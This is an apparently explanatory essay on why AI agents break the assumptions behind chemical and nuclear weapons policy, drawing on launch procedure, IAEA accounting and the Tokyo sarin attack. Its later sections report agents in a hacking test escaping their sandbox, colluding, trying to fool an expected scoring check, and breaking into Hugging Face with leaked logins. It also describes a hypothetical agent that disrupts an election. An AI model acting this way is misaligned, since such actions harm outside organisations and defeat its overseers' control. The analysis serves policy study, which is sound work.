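# Why agentic AI breaks the causal assumptions behind chemical and nuclear weapons policy

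## How a chemical or nuclear attack comes about, and what policy assumed

Chemical weapons injure and kill by poisoning, and nuclear weapons by the energy released when atomic nuclei split or fuse. They differ enormously in cost and scale, but both are passive weapons, meaning devices or substances that cause harm only when a person releases, fires or places them. A warhead can sit in a silo for decades without hurting anyone. Because a person has to act, governments built their policies around people and their access to weapons. They guard the materials, vet those who handle them, try to identify whoever used a weapon, and threaten to punish the person or state responsible.

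Many writers on artificial intelligence now borrow from chemical and nuclear weapons policies. Those policies are a doubtful fit for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as code, browsers and online accounts. An agent may harm a target that no person chose. If so, the problem is in the policies' causal assumptions, the beliefs about how harm happens that they depend on. Officials seldom write these assumptions down, but tracing an attack from the decision to the harm makes them clearest.

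### A nuclear launch

The United States plans its nuclear strikes years before any crisis. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) describes the process in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority. Each new president keeps or replaces the written guidance on what nuclear forces are for. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then select targets and choose a weapon for each, based on the weapon's explosive yield, range and accuracy and the target's size and vulnerability. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The resulting menu of strikes goes into a "black book," which an officer carries close to the president at all times.

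If another state fires first, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars can confirm the missiles and estimate where they came from and where they will land. Officers assess the warning and bring in steadily more senior people until the president joins the call. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten of those minutes to decide. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the whole network for warning, command and communication consists of some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

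Only the president can order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. He proves who he is with a code printed on a card. The command center at the Pentagon turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. Launch crews open locked safes and compare the codes in the message with their own. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people. On land, each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and a launch depends on a vote among the crews. After launch, the missile flies to its target and the warhead explodes without any further human decision.

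Actual decisions can be less orderly than this chain. Knight-Boyle shows from declassified papers that General Leslie Groves wrote the directive to bomb Hiroshima, that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it, and that President Truman did not start the process. The decision was spread across more people than Truman's memoirs suggest, but historians can still name them.

### The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway

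Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with members in several countries and, by one leader's estimate, about $1.5 billion. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, told senior members in 1993 to develop sarin, a nerve agent. The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and had little experience. A front company bought the raw materials. The engineers bought first-rate equipment over the counter and built a plant inside a supposed shrine near Mount Fuji, designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year.

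The cult first killed with sarin in June 1994, in the city of Matsumoto. Three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult lived in a dormitory there. Members parked a converted refrigerator truck nearby and released a cloud of sarin, which a light breeze carried into the surrounding homes. Seven people soon died and about 200 spent at least a night in the hospital. That summer an accident closed the plant, and the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers to help restart it.

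Early in 1995 the Japanese press began to report on investigations into the cult. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara expected a police raid and ordered a sarin attack on the subway to prevent it. On the morning of March 20, five senior members carried plastic bags of liquid sarin onto trains on three lines that all pass through Kasumigaseki, the station that serves most of the ministries and the national police headquarters. The men pierced the bags with their umbrella tips, and the sarin spread across the floor and evaporated. Thirteen people died and more than 5,800 were injured. Within 48 hours police were raiding the cult's buildings across Japan.

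### Six assumptions

The policies meant to stop an American president from launching a nuclear attack and a cult member from carrying out a chemical one rest on the same six assumptions. Some of these hold much better for one kind of weapon than for the other.

(1) The weapon is inert until a person acts. Control over release depends on this assumption. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American command system is meant to let the president authorize a strike and "to prevent unauthorized or accidental use." The codes, safes and paired officers serve the second purpose, and they make sense only if a weapon that nobody touches stays harmless. Aum's sarin bags had no locks, but someone still had to puncture them.

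Some states have departed from the assumption that a human decides to launch. In a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman notes that Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semiautomated Soviet system for passing launch authority downward if a strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. Even so, people, not the machine, chose in advance the condition that triggers such a system.

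(2) The weapon needs scarce material. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend on this more than on secrecy. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), points out that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew there was no single "secret" of the bomb to keep. The physics was spreading. But only uranium and plutonium are suitable as bomb fuel, and a country cannot easily hide the effort of producing them in the right form.

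The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, therefore keeps books on the material. Its method, nuclear material accounting, resembles a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator of a plant measures what is there at the start of a period, records what comes in and goes out, and measures again at the end. The IAEA defines the "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as

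MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock as measured. Take a plant that opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 600 kg. The books say that 200 kg should remain. If the operator finds only 197 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. In a store of countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the figure should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids some gap is normal, since no measurement is exact, and the inspectors have to judge whether error alone could explain it.

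They also need to know how large a loss would matter. For this the IAEA uses the "significant quantity," the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. A second set of figures estimates how long a state would need to turn what it had taken into the metal parts of a bomb:

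| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3–12 months |

The amount of material and the time needed to convert it determine how often inspectors must visit. The aim is to prevent anyone from removing a significant quantity and finishing the conversion between two visits.

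George Moore warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) against reading the agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium as the least that a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it. Measurement error is a further weakness. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when it checks the plutonium against the records. If the plant handles 800 kg between two stocktakes, the uncertainty is 8 kg, a full significant quantity, even when nothing has been stolen. Inspectors therefore use seals and surveillance as well.

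Scarce materials are much less of a barrier to chemical weapons. Aum could buy the materials it needed but lacked experienced staff. States rely instead on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty in force since 1997 that bans these weapons and provides for inspection. Some writers propose controlling computing power as the scarce material for AI, but Panda is doubtful. He argues in the Federation of American Scientists volume that inspectors know from physics roughly how much plutonium is dangerous, but nobody can state a comparable amount of computing, because data, training methods and system design also matter.

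(3) People make every decision leading to an attack. Vetting, chains of command and conspiracy law all rely on intervening with the people involved. The American military, for example, screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. One person in the chain can also disrupt an attack. Shortly before the sarin attack, Aum planned to spray botulinum toxin, a biological poison, from briefcases at Kasumigaseki station. But the member responsible for loading the sprayers chose not to put the toxin in, and nobody was harmed.

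Such refusals are not reliable. American officers must carry out legal orders from a competent authority, and the Congressional Research Service considers it more likely that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. In Tokyo, five men did pierce the bags. But as long as the assumption holds, each step involves somebody whom a government can screen, persuade, frighten or arrest.

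(4) Physics determines the weapon's effects. Military planners can match a warhead to a target, and lawyers can judge whether a strike is proportionate, only because they can work out beforehand what the explosion would do. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 described the catastrophic risks of nuclear use as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain and changing.

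Releasing a gas fixes who is harmed, even though the attacker cannot predict exactly who that will be. In Matsumoto, the cult wanted to hurt three judges, and the wind carried the sarin through a neighborhood. But the cloud could not search for the judges or try another route when a window was shut. Once the valve was open, chemistry and weather settled the outcome, which is all the assumption requires.

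(5) The act leaves traces that lead to whoever committed it. Retaliation and prosecution both require attribution, which means finding out who caused an attack and whether they intended it. Satellites and radar show where a missile was launched. Even a secret nuclear test leaves traces. After the first Soviet test in 1949, as Rehman recounts in the Modern War Institute essay, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air with special paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb, and accepted it only after seeing further intelligence.

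In the Japanese case, the evidence led to the cult, but the cult had time to strike again before anyone acted on it. Police in Nagano prefecture traced purchases of sarin's raw materials to the cult's front company within a month of the Matsumoto attack, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. On January 1, 1995, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported sarin residue in the soil outside the cult's plant. The cult attacked the subway eleven weeks later.

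(6) The author has something to lose. This is the basis of deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than the gain. During the Cold War, American doctrine held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to retaliate even after a massive attack with little warning, which is why the launch system is so fast. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have that ability. The threat works on leaders who value their cities, their armies or their own lives.

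States make a similar threat to individuals through criminal law, and Japan carried it out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, courts sentenced twelve cult members, including Asahara, to death for the subway attack. Police caught the last fugitive in 2012, and Japan hanged Asahara in 2018. The threat of punishment had not deterred him. He preached that a world war was coming and that only his followers would survive it, so ordinary threats probably weighed less with him than with most people. He did fear losing his organization to the police, and that fear led him to order the attack. Of the six assumptions, this one was the weakest even before AI.

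### The claim that AI is different

The historian Yuval Noah Harari states the thesis most bluntly in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. He argues that every earlier technology was a tool: "You invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb." An AI, he says, starts to make such decisions itself, including which new AIs to develop. He also says that even the most brilliant physicist cannot build a bomb alone, because she needs miners, engineers and farmers to feed them all, and somebody has to persuade these millions to join the project. Together, the two remarks challenge mainly assumption (3), but also (1). They mix fact with forecast, since banks already let software decide on loans, but an AI that picks cities to bomb is a prediction. Critics answer that AI remains a tool whose users set its goals.

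Rehman's version in the Modern War Institute essay is narrower and easier to defend. He writes that nuclear security "ultimately boils down to controlling people," which is done through locks, treaties and chains of command. Keeping AI safe "is also about controlling an intelligent system," one that could outwit the people who built it. Even the doomsday device that people feared during the Cold War had no will of its own. Rehman still sees a point in controlling people, and he expects advanced AI to speed up and distort the workings of nuclear deterrence without abolishing them. He is writing mainly about superintelligence, a system that would surpass humans in every intellectual field, which leaves open how much of his point applies to the agents that companies sell today.

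Harari and Rehman's thesis is about harm whose details no user chose. It differs from the more familiar thesis that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear technology is the standard example, since the same material can fuel a reactor or a bomb. AI is dual-use too, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that a wider variety of people could misuse it. But worries about dual use are about what people will choose to do, and all six assumptions can hold even if those worries are justified.

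The thesis also does not require AI to have transformed the older weapons. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical arms. They concluded that AI had so far brought evolutionary rather than revolutionary change to how such weapons spread. Making and delivering the weapons still took physical work, and intent remained decisive. This is expert opinion from September 2025 about a fast-moving field, and Bajema and Zarka note that there are few real cases to study. Even if they are right, an AI agent that does damage through software, or by getting people to do things for it, needs no warhead or nerve agent, and controls on plutonium would not affect it.

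Still, the nuclear comparison is common in discussions of AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in AI Frontiers, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates have each drawn it. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that study the nuclear past to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory. Because she included only works that use the comparison, the count doesn't show what share of all writing on AI governance uses it.

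Hatz gives a good but incomplete defense of the analogy. She argues that the two technologies need not be alike for researchers to borrow the vocabulary of deterrence or learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. She lists the main differences that the 43 works bring up: AI is software rather than a physical substance, it advances faster, private companies lead it, inspectors would struggle to verify anything about it, and governments disagree on how dangerous it is. She does not list the possibility that AI might act on its own, which is the difference Harari and Rehman care about most.

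## What separates an agent from a weapon that waits to be used

An AI agent has two parts. One is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The other is an ordinary program, often called a harness, which sends text to the model and carries out some of what the model writes back. Running the two in a loop could let AI act on its own.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes. For example, a user might ask it to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

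1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the user's goal, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the computer's current state.
2. The model produces a reply. This is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that displays a file.
3. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command.
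4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt. The result may be the contents of the file, or an error message.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now change its approach. One of Codex's tools exists only to update the plan.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. If the prompt grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version and continues. The prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission. Otherwise the user sets a goal at the start and gets control back at the end.

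Many products that use a language model are not agents. In its guide *Building effective agents*, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which the developer fixes the order of steps in code. For example, a workflow might have the model draft an advertisement and then translate it. An agent directs the process itself and picks tools as it goes. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where a developer can't predict how many steps are needed or set them in advance. It also warns that mistakes can compound and that users need some trust in the model's decisions.

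The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI as moving from a "passive, supportive tool" to something that can increasingly define courses of action for its user as well as carry them out. A warhead or a bag of sarin has nothing like steps 4 and 5, because its effects on the world never influence what it does next.

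### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would behave differently had its actions affected the world in a different way. This test is stricter than asking whether the system has a feedback loop, since even a thermostat has one. It measures the temperature, switches the heater and measures again. A company that sets a price to maximize profit passes the test, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

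Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and heads left or right. Three out of four times it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left the rest. In a causal diagram, where an arrow means "affects," this looks like:

direction chosen → where the mouse ends up → whether it gets the cheese

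If the mouse heads right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

where the first term covers arriving on the right and finding the cheese there, and the second covers slipping left on a day when the cheese is on the left. Heading left gives only 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right just 10 percent of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start heading left.

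Kenton and colleagues represent the change by adding a second row to the diagram, with one entry above each of the first three: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual place of the cheese. Arrows run from the last two to the mouse's rule, against the direction of the first row, because facts about what happens later shape the choice that comes first. Purely physical systems lack such arrows. Air temperature, for example, depends on altitude by the same law everywhere, and the law doesn't adjust to bring about some result.

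The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was. So the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

When a gunner fires an artillery shell filled with poison gas, the aim affects where the cloud drifts, which determines who breathes it in. If the wind turns before firing, a gunner who knows about it will aim elsewhere or wait, so the wind affects the aim only through the gunner. If the wind turns after firing, the cloud drifts with it, perhaps over the gunner's own side. Only the gunner can adapt to the wind and so pass the test for an agent, which is why it made sense for chemical weapons policy to concentrate on the gunner.

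Suppose a company tells an AI agent to fetch a customer list from a database, and the account it has been using stops working. In the causal diagram, the route the agent chooses affects whether it gets into the database, which affects whether it has the list. The error message goes into the prompt, and the model may respond by looking for a backup copy, trying another account or asking an administrator. To check whether it does this to get the list, a tester could rerun the task with the account still blocked but the list already in the agent's folder. An agent pursuing the list should then leave the database alone, while one that keeps looking for passwords is following a habit or has some other goal.

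Kenton and colleagues' analysis may imply that an AI agent is no more an agent than a thermostat is. A thermostat connected to a machine that cools the room will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, though its designers would have built it differently had they known about the connection. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with its designers. They reach the same verdict on most systems that learn by trial and error in training. The behavior of these systems stops adapting once training ends, so the agency belongs to the training process. Developers fix a language model's parameters before selling it, so the same reasoning might apply to an AI agent built on one.

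Fixed parameters probably don't stop a language model from adapting, because step 4 of the loop changes its prompt. If the new prompt includes the news that the heater now cools, the model can act on it. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale, which ranks systems by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They judge on conceptual grounds, rather than by measurement, that language models likely belong on the highest level, since people can teach them through the prompt as well as through training text.

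Tom Everitt, who worked on both pieces, made a related distinction in the comments under Zachary Kenton's forum summary, also titled *Discovering Agents* (2022). He wanted to identify "proper agents," which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from whatever designed, evolved or trained them. He thought people qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that ants probably don't. He called these thoughts half-developed, but they suggest that the version of the test that matters most for weapons policy is whether the system can adapt, without its makers' help, to an obstacle they didn't foresee.

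The test is less precise in practice than it looks in the diagrams. In the same comments, the researcher Ryan Carey objected that it requires first deciding what counts as a system's rule for choosing, and he doubted that this has an objectively right answer. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example of a single causal model that can be drawn with or without the second row, and the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler includes. These are good reasons not to expect an agent detector, but they matter less for a simple comparison between a gas cloud and a program that looks for another password.

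The evidence on how consistently language models pursue goals is mixed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test closer to the mouse, in which a language-model agent had to reach a goal on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. The agent did worse as the task got harder, but rearranging the grid without making it harder had little effect. The researchers also found that the agent had a rough internal map of its position and the goal, and that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A grid is much simpler than a company network, but an agent that merely repeated a memorized path would probably have done worse on the rearranged grids.

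None of this requires a mind or a wish to survive. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A human has more of it than a fish, and a fish has more than a thermostat. In their account, a navigation app can be somewhat goal-directed without any drive to preserve itself.

### Mines, missiles, germs and worms

Causing harm without a further order does not by itself separate AI agents from older weapons. A landmine can explode under somebody's foot decades after a soldier laid it. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, it responds to a condition that people set in advance. The people who laid it chose the place and the trigger, though not the victim, and the mine does not move if villagers start using a different path.

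A heat-seeking missile comes closer to an agent because it changes course when its target turns, but its designers built in that response, as they would for a thermostat. When a pilot drops burning flares, an older missile may follow them and cannot work out that it has made a mistake, so engineers have to build a better sensor.

Pathogens are a harder case for the claim that AI agents are new. A contagious disease spreads without orders, crosses borders and can return to the country that released it. It also gets around obstacles, since strains that escape people's immunity leave more descendants. On Dennett's scale, this is adaptation by evolution. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations, in contrast to a person who puts on a coat when cold. A single virus can't try something else when a mask stops it. Evolution also favors whatever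 spreads, which need not be what the attacker wanted.

In June 2017 attackers hid NotPetya, a self-spreading program, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting package, and it disabled computers at companies around the world. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017, at more than $14 billion. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and had "no adaptive logic." NotPetya could enter a computer through flaws in Windows or with passwords taken from machines it had already infected. Its programmers had written in each of these methods, and it could not infect a computer if none of them worked.

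| | Acts without a further order? | Chooses its means? | Replans when blocked? | Recruits others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, when someone treads on it | No | No | No |
| Homing missile | Yes, during its flight | No | Corrects its course but keeps the same method | No |
| Pathogen | Yes | No | Only over generations, by evolving | Infects people, who spread it without meaning to |
| NotPetya | Yes | Only from methods its programmers wrote in | Can try another built-in method | Infects other computers |
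| AI agent | Yes, until the task ends or someone stops it | Yes, within the limits of its tools and permissions | Yes | Can write to people and hand work to other AI models |

The first column contains nothing new. The assumption that a weapon is inert until a person acts was already a simplification, and governments dealt with the exceptions partly by banning them, with most states joining treaties against antipersonnel mines and biological weapons. Software also doesn't have to be an agent to do enormous harm to victims nobody individually selected, as the NotPetya malware showed.

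AI agents differ from older weapons in the two middle columns. When older weapons got past an obstacle, they used a response that a designer or evolution had already provided, so defenders could study the weapon and list what it might do. An AI agent can devise a method that isn't on any such list. When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent, and they considered independent decision-making in the last stage of an attack the weakest part. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, while trying to get a high score on a security test.

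### What comes from being software

NotPetya isn't an agent, but it has almost every feature that people cite to explain why AI is harder to control than plutonium. It needs almost no resources to copy itself, and it gives off no heat or radiation that a satellite or an aircraft could detect. Private ownership isn't unique to agents either, since companies own most of the world's software. The differences Hatz lists between AI and nuclear technology are real, but most of them would remain even if no AI system ever chose an action for itself.

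Some arguments that seem to be about agents are really about how easily software can be copied. Dubber and Lazar point out that code spreads in a way that bomb fuel does not. After the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, less skilled attackers quickly got hold of them, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both used them. A treaty limiting access to such tools would have failed for the same reason whether or not the tools could plan.

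A weapon can also have agency without being easy to copy. An armed robot that selected its own targets would still run out of fuel and ammunition, and Dubber and Lazar compare a single runaway machine to an industrial accident. The most capable AI agents fall between the robot and the worm. Their models are vastly larger than a few hundred kilobytes and need powerful chips, so one can't hide on just any office computer. Dubber and Lazar reply that a model could run in pieces across many machines, and that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being detected in time. They admit that the pieces would communicate slowly. They regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years, though that forecast may be wrong.

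Agency and self-copying would be most dangerous together. NotPetya copied itself because it was programmed to. An agent might copy itself because copies would help it finish its task or make it harder to stop. Dubber and Lazar's warning about a global catastrophe depends on this possibility.

The distinction matters for choosing defenses. Dividing a network into segments and keeping manual controls for power and water plants would limit the damage from either a worm or an agent, and Dubber and Lazar concede that security experts have long recommended both. Other precautions, such as restricting which tools an agent can use or requiring a person's approval at certain steps, make sense only for agents. These are easy to get wrong. Bolin explains that the "sandbox" in Codex, which restricts the files and network connections that commands can reach, covers only the built-in command tool. Tools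 that users add need their own safeguards.

Software is enough to invalidate one of the six assumptions behind chemical and nuclear policy, that weapons depend on scarce material. The assumption that people make every decision fails only when the software is an agent.

### The objection that AI is a tool

Many people reject the word "agent" for AI. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to Harari's claim on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent." Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on itself, which machines currently can't do. She considers AI an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control.

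This is a reasonable definition of agency in persons, but weapons policy can use a less demanding one. Somebody defending a database needs to know whether a blocked intruder will try another way in, and that doesn't depend on whether the intruder reflects on itself. Margaryan doesn't deny that software can change its methods in response to results. An AI agent is a tool by her definition and an agent by the causal test, without contradiction.

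Her political argument is harder to answer. She writes that attributing agency to machines takes it away from individuals and in effect gives it to the people who design and control the machines. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted others to make a similar point. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behavior and neglect the design environment and management's decisions may end up making the company's defense for it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, adds that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from hacking outside servers.

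The agent loop partly supports these critics, because people decide which tools the agent can use, what permissions it has, whether it can reach the internet and when it must stop to ask. "Rogue" is also a poor word for what happened. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed.

But Woodward's remark fits the thesis better than the idea of an ordinary tool. The researchers asked the agent to succeed on a security test, and it broke into another company to do so. It harmed a target nobody had picked, without rebelling. Higgins goes further and says that AI cannot take independent actions, yet he also reports that OpenAI's agents behaved in ways the company had not predicted. He is right if "independent" means free of human causes, but a landmine isn't independent in that sense either. The relevant fact for policy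 is that the people who made the decisions about access did not choose the target.

The thermostat isn't an agent alone, but it is part of one if its designers are included. Likewise, an investigator who wants to know how the break-in became possible should study the software together with the company, including the managers who approved the test, but an engineer trying to stop the break-in halfway through has to study the software, because the next move will come from it. Calling the software an agent doesn't excuse anyone unless someone also claims that no human was responsible. The thesis depends only on the narrower claim that no human chose the target.

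### The objection that people can supply the agency

Even if some software is agentic, that may not matter much. Suppose an intelligence service has a system that is very good at finding software flaws and writing persuasive messages but has no strategy of its own. Officers could choose the target, break the operation into steps, assign the system the steps it does well, and decide when to strike and when to hide. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, similarly had no agency, and people spent years planning its use. A far more capable system under human direction might cause a catastrophe, perhaps sooner than an AI agent could, because AI may become skilled at particular tasks before it can plan reliably over long periods.

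This is a good argument against worrying only about autonomous AI, but it does little to weaken the thesis about causal assumptions. People chose Stuxnet's target, so there was somebody to identify, threaten or bind by treaty, even if doing so was difficult. The argument does limit how much the thesis covers, since much of what people fear from AI is misuse.

Human direction also imposes limits, because officers can supervise only so many operations at once, and their communications with one another and with the system leave evidence for investigators. An operation run through an AI agent needs much less supervision and communication. Anyone in a hurry will therefore be tempted to leave more of the choices to the software, and there is no clear point at which a tool under human direction becomes an agent.

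Dubber and Lazar describe a hypothetical attack in this middle ground. A state gives its system one instruction, to "disrupt elections in country X." The system finds the electoral commission, breaks into its network and reads its internal documents. It learns that the commission prints the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and the backups eight days before. The state chose the country and the aim, and other governments could still hold it responsible, but the software chose the institution, the method and the date. The operation also needed no human participant who could have stopped it, as the Aum member did by leaving the toxin out of the sprayers.

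## Harm done through software tools: the intrusions of 2026

In the election attack that Dubber and Lazar imagine, a state still chooses the target country. People had less control over the targets in the real intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Staff told AI agents to attack a practice target as part of a test, and the agents broke into outside organizations that nobody at either company had in mind.

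Before releasing a new model, AI companies run such tests to find out how well it can hack. The usual format is "capture the flag," in which the tester hides secret text, the flag, on another computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. To measure everything the model can do, the tester turns off the filters that normally block hacking. The target is supposed to be fictional, and the test computers disconnected from the internet.

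### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In each task, the agent gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack on a program set up for the task. The instructions told agents to use only that flaw and warned them that any other method would fail, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

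Some of the tasks are impossible because not every flaw lets an attacker in. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks in the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting July 7 and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the full review, they had a method for producing the right flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents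 could have passed by submitting their flags, but they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

This mistake led them to Hugging Face. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and had gone there to steal them. But Wijk and colleagues later found that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and that most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. One agent had noticed a restricted collection on Hugging Face of recorded runs from a similar test and asked the others whether anyone had a login. Another agent found working logins that had leaked onto the public internet. On July 11 agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part in all.

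People therefore started the causal chain by ordering the agents to attack a particular program inside the test, but nobody chose the victim or the route. OpenAI itself refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed." To list the likely victims beforehand, a security officer would have had to predict that the agents would misread a research paper, and then guess where they would look for more information about it.

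Other agents supplied some of the causal links that people usually supply. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before acting, that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. The Aum attack failed when a member left the toxin out of the sprayers because nobody else was doing his job, whereas in this attack hundreds of copies of the same model could do any job that one of them refused.

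OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for several other company systems. They also put some private data on public pages. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Whenever it sent the company's cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents also got into four accounts on other services. This was a serious breach of confidentiality, but a much smaller harm than those that governments designed their weapons policies to prevent.

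### Who knew what, and when

The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
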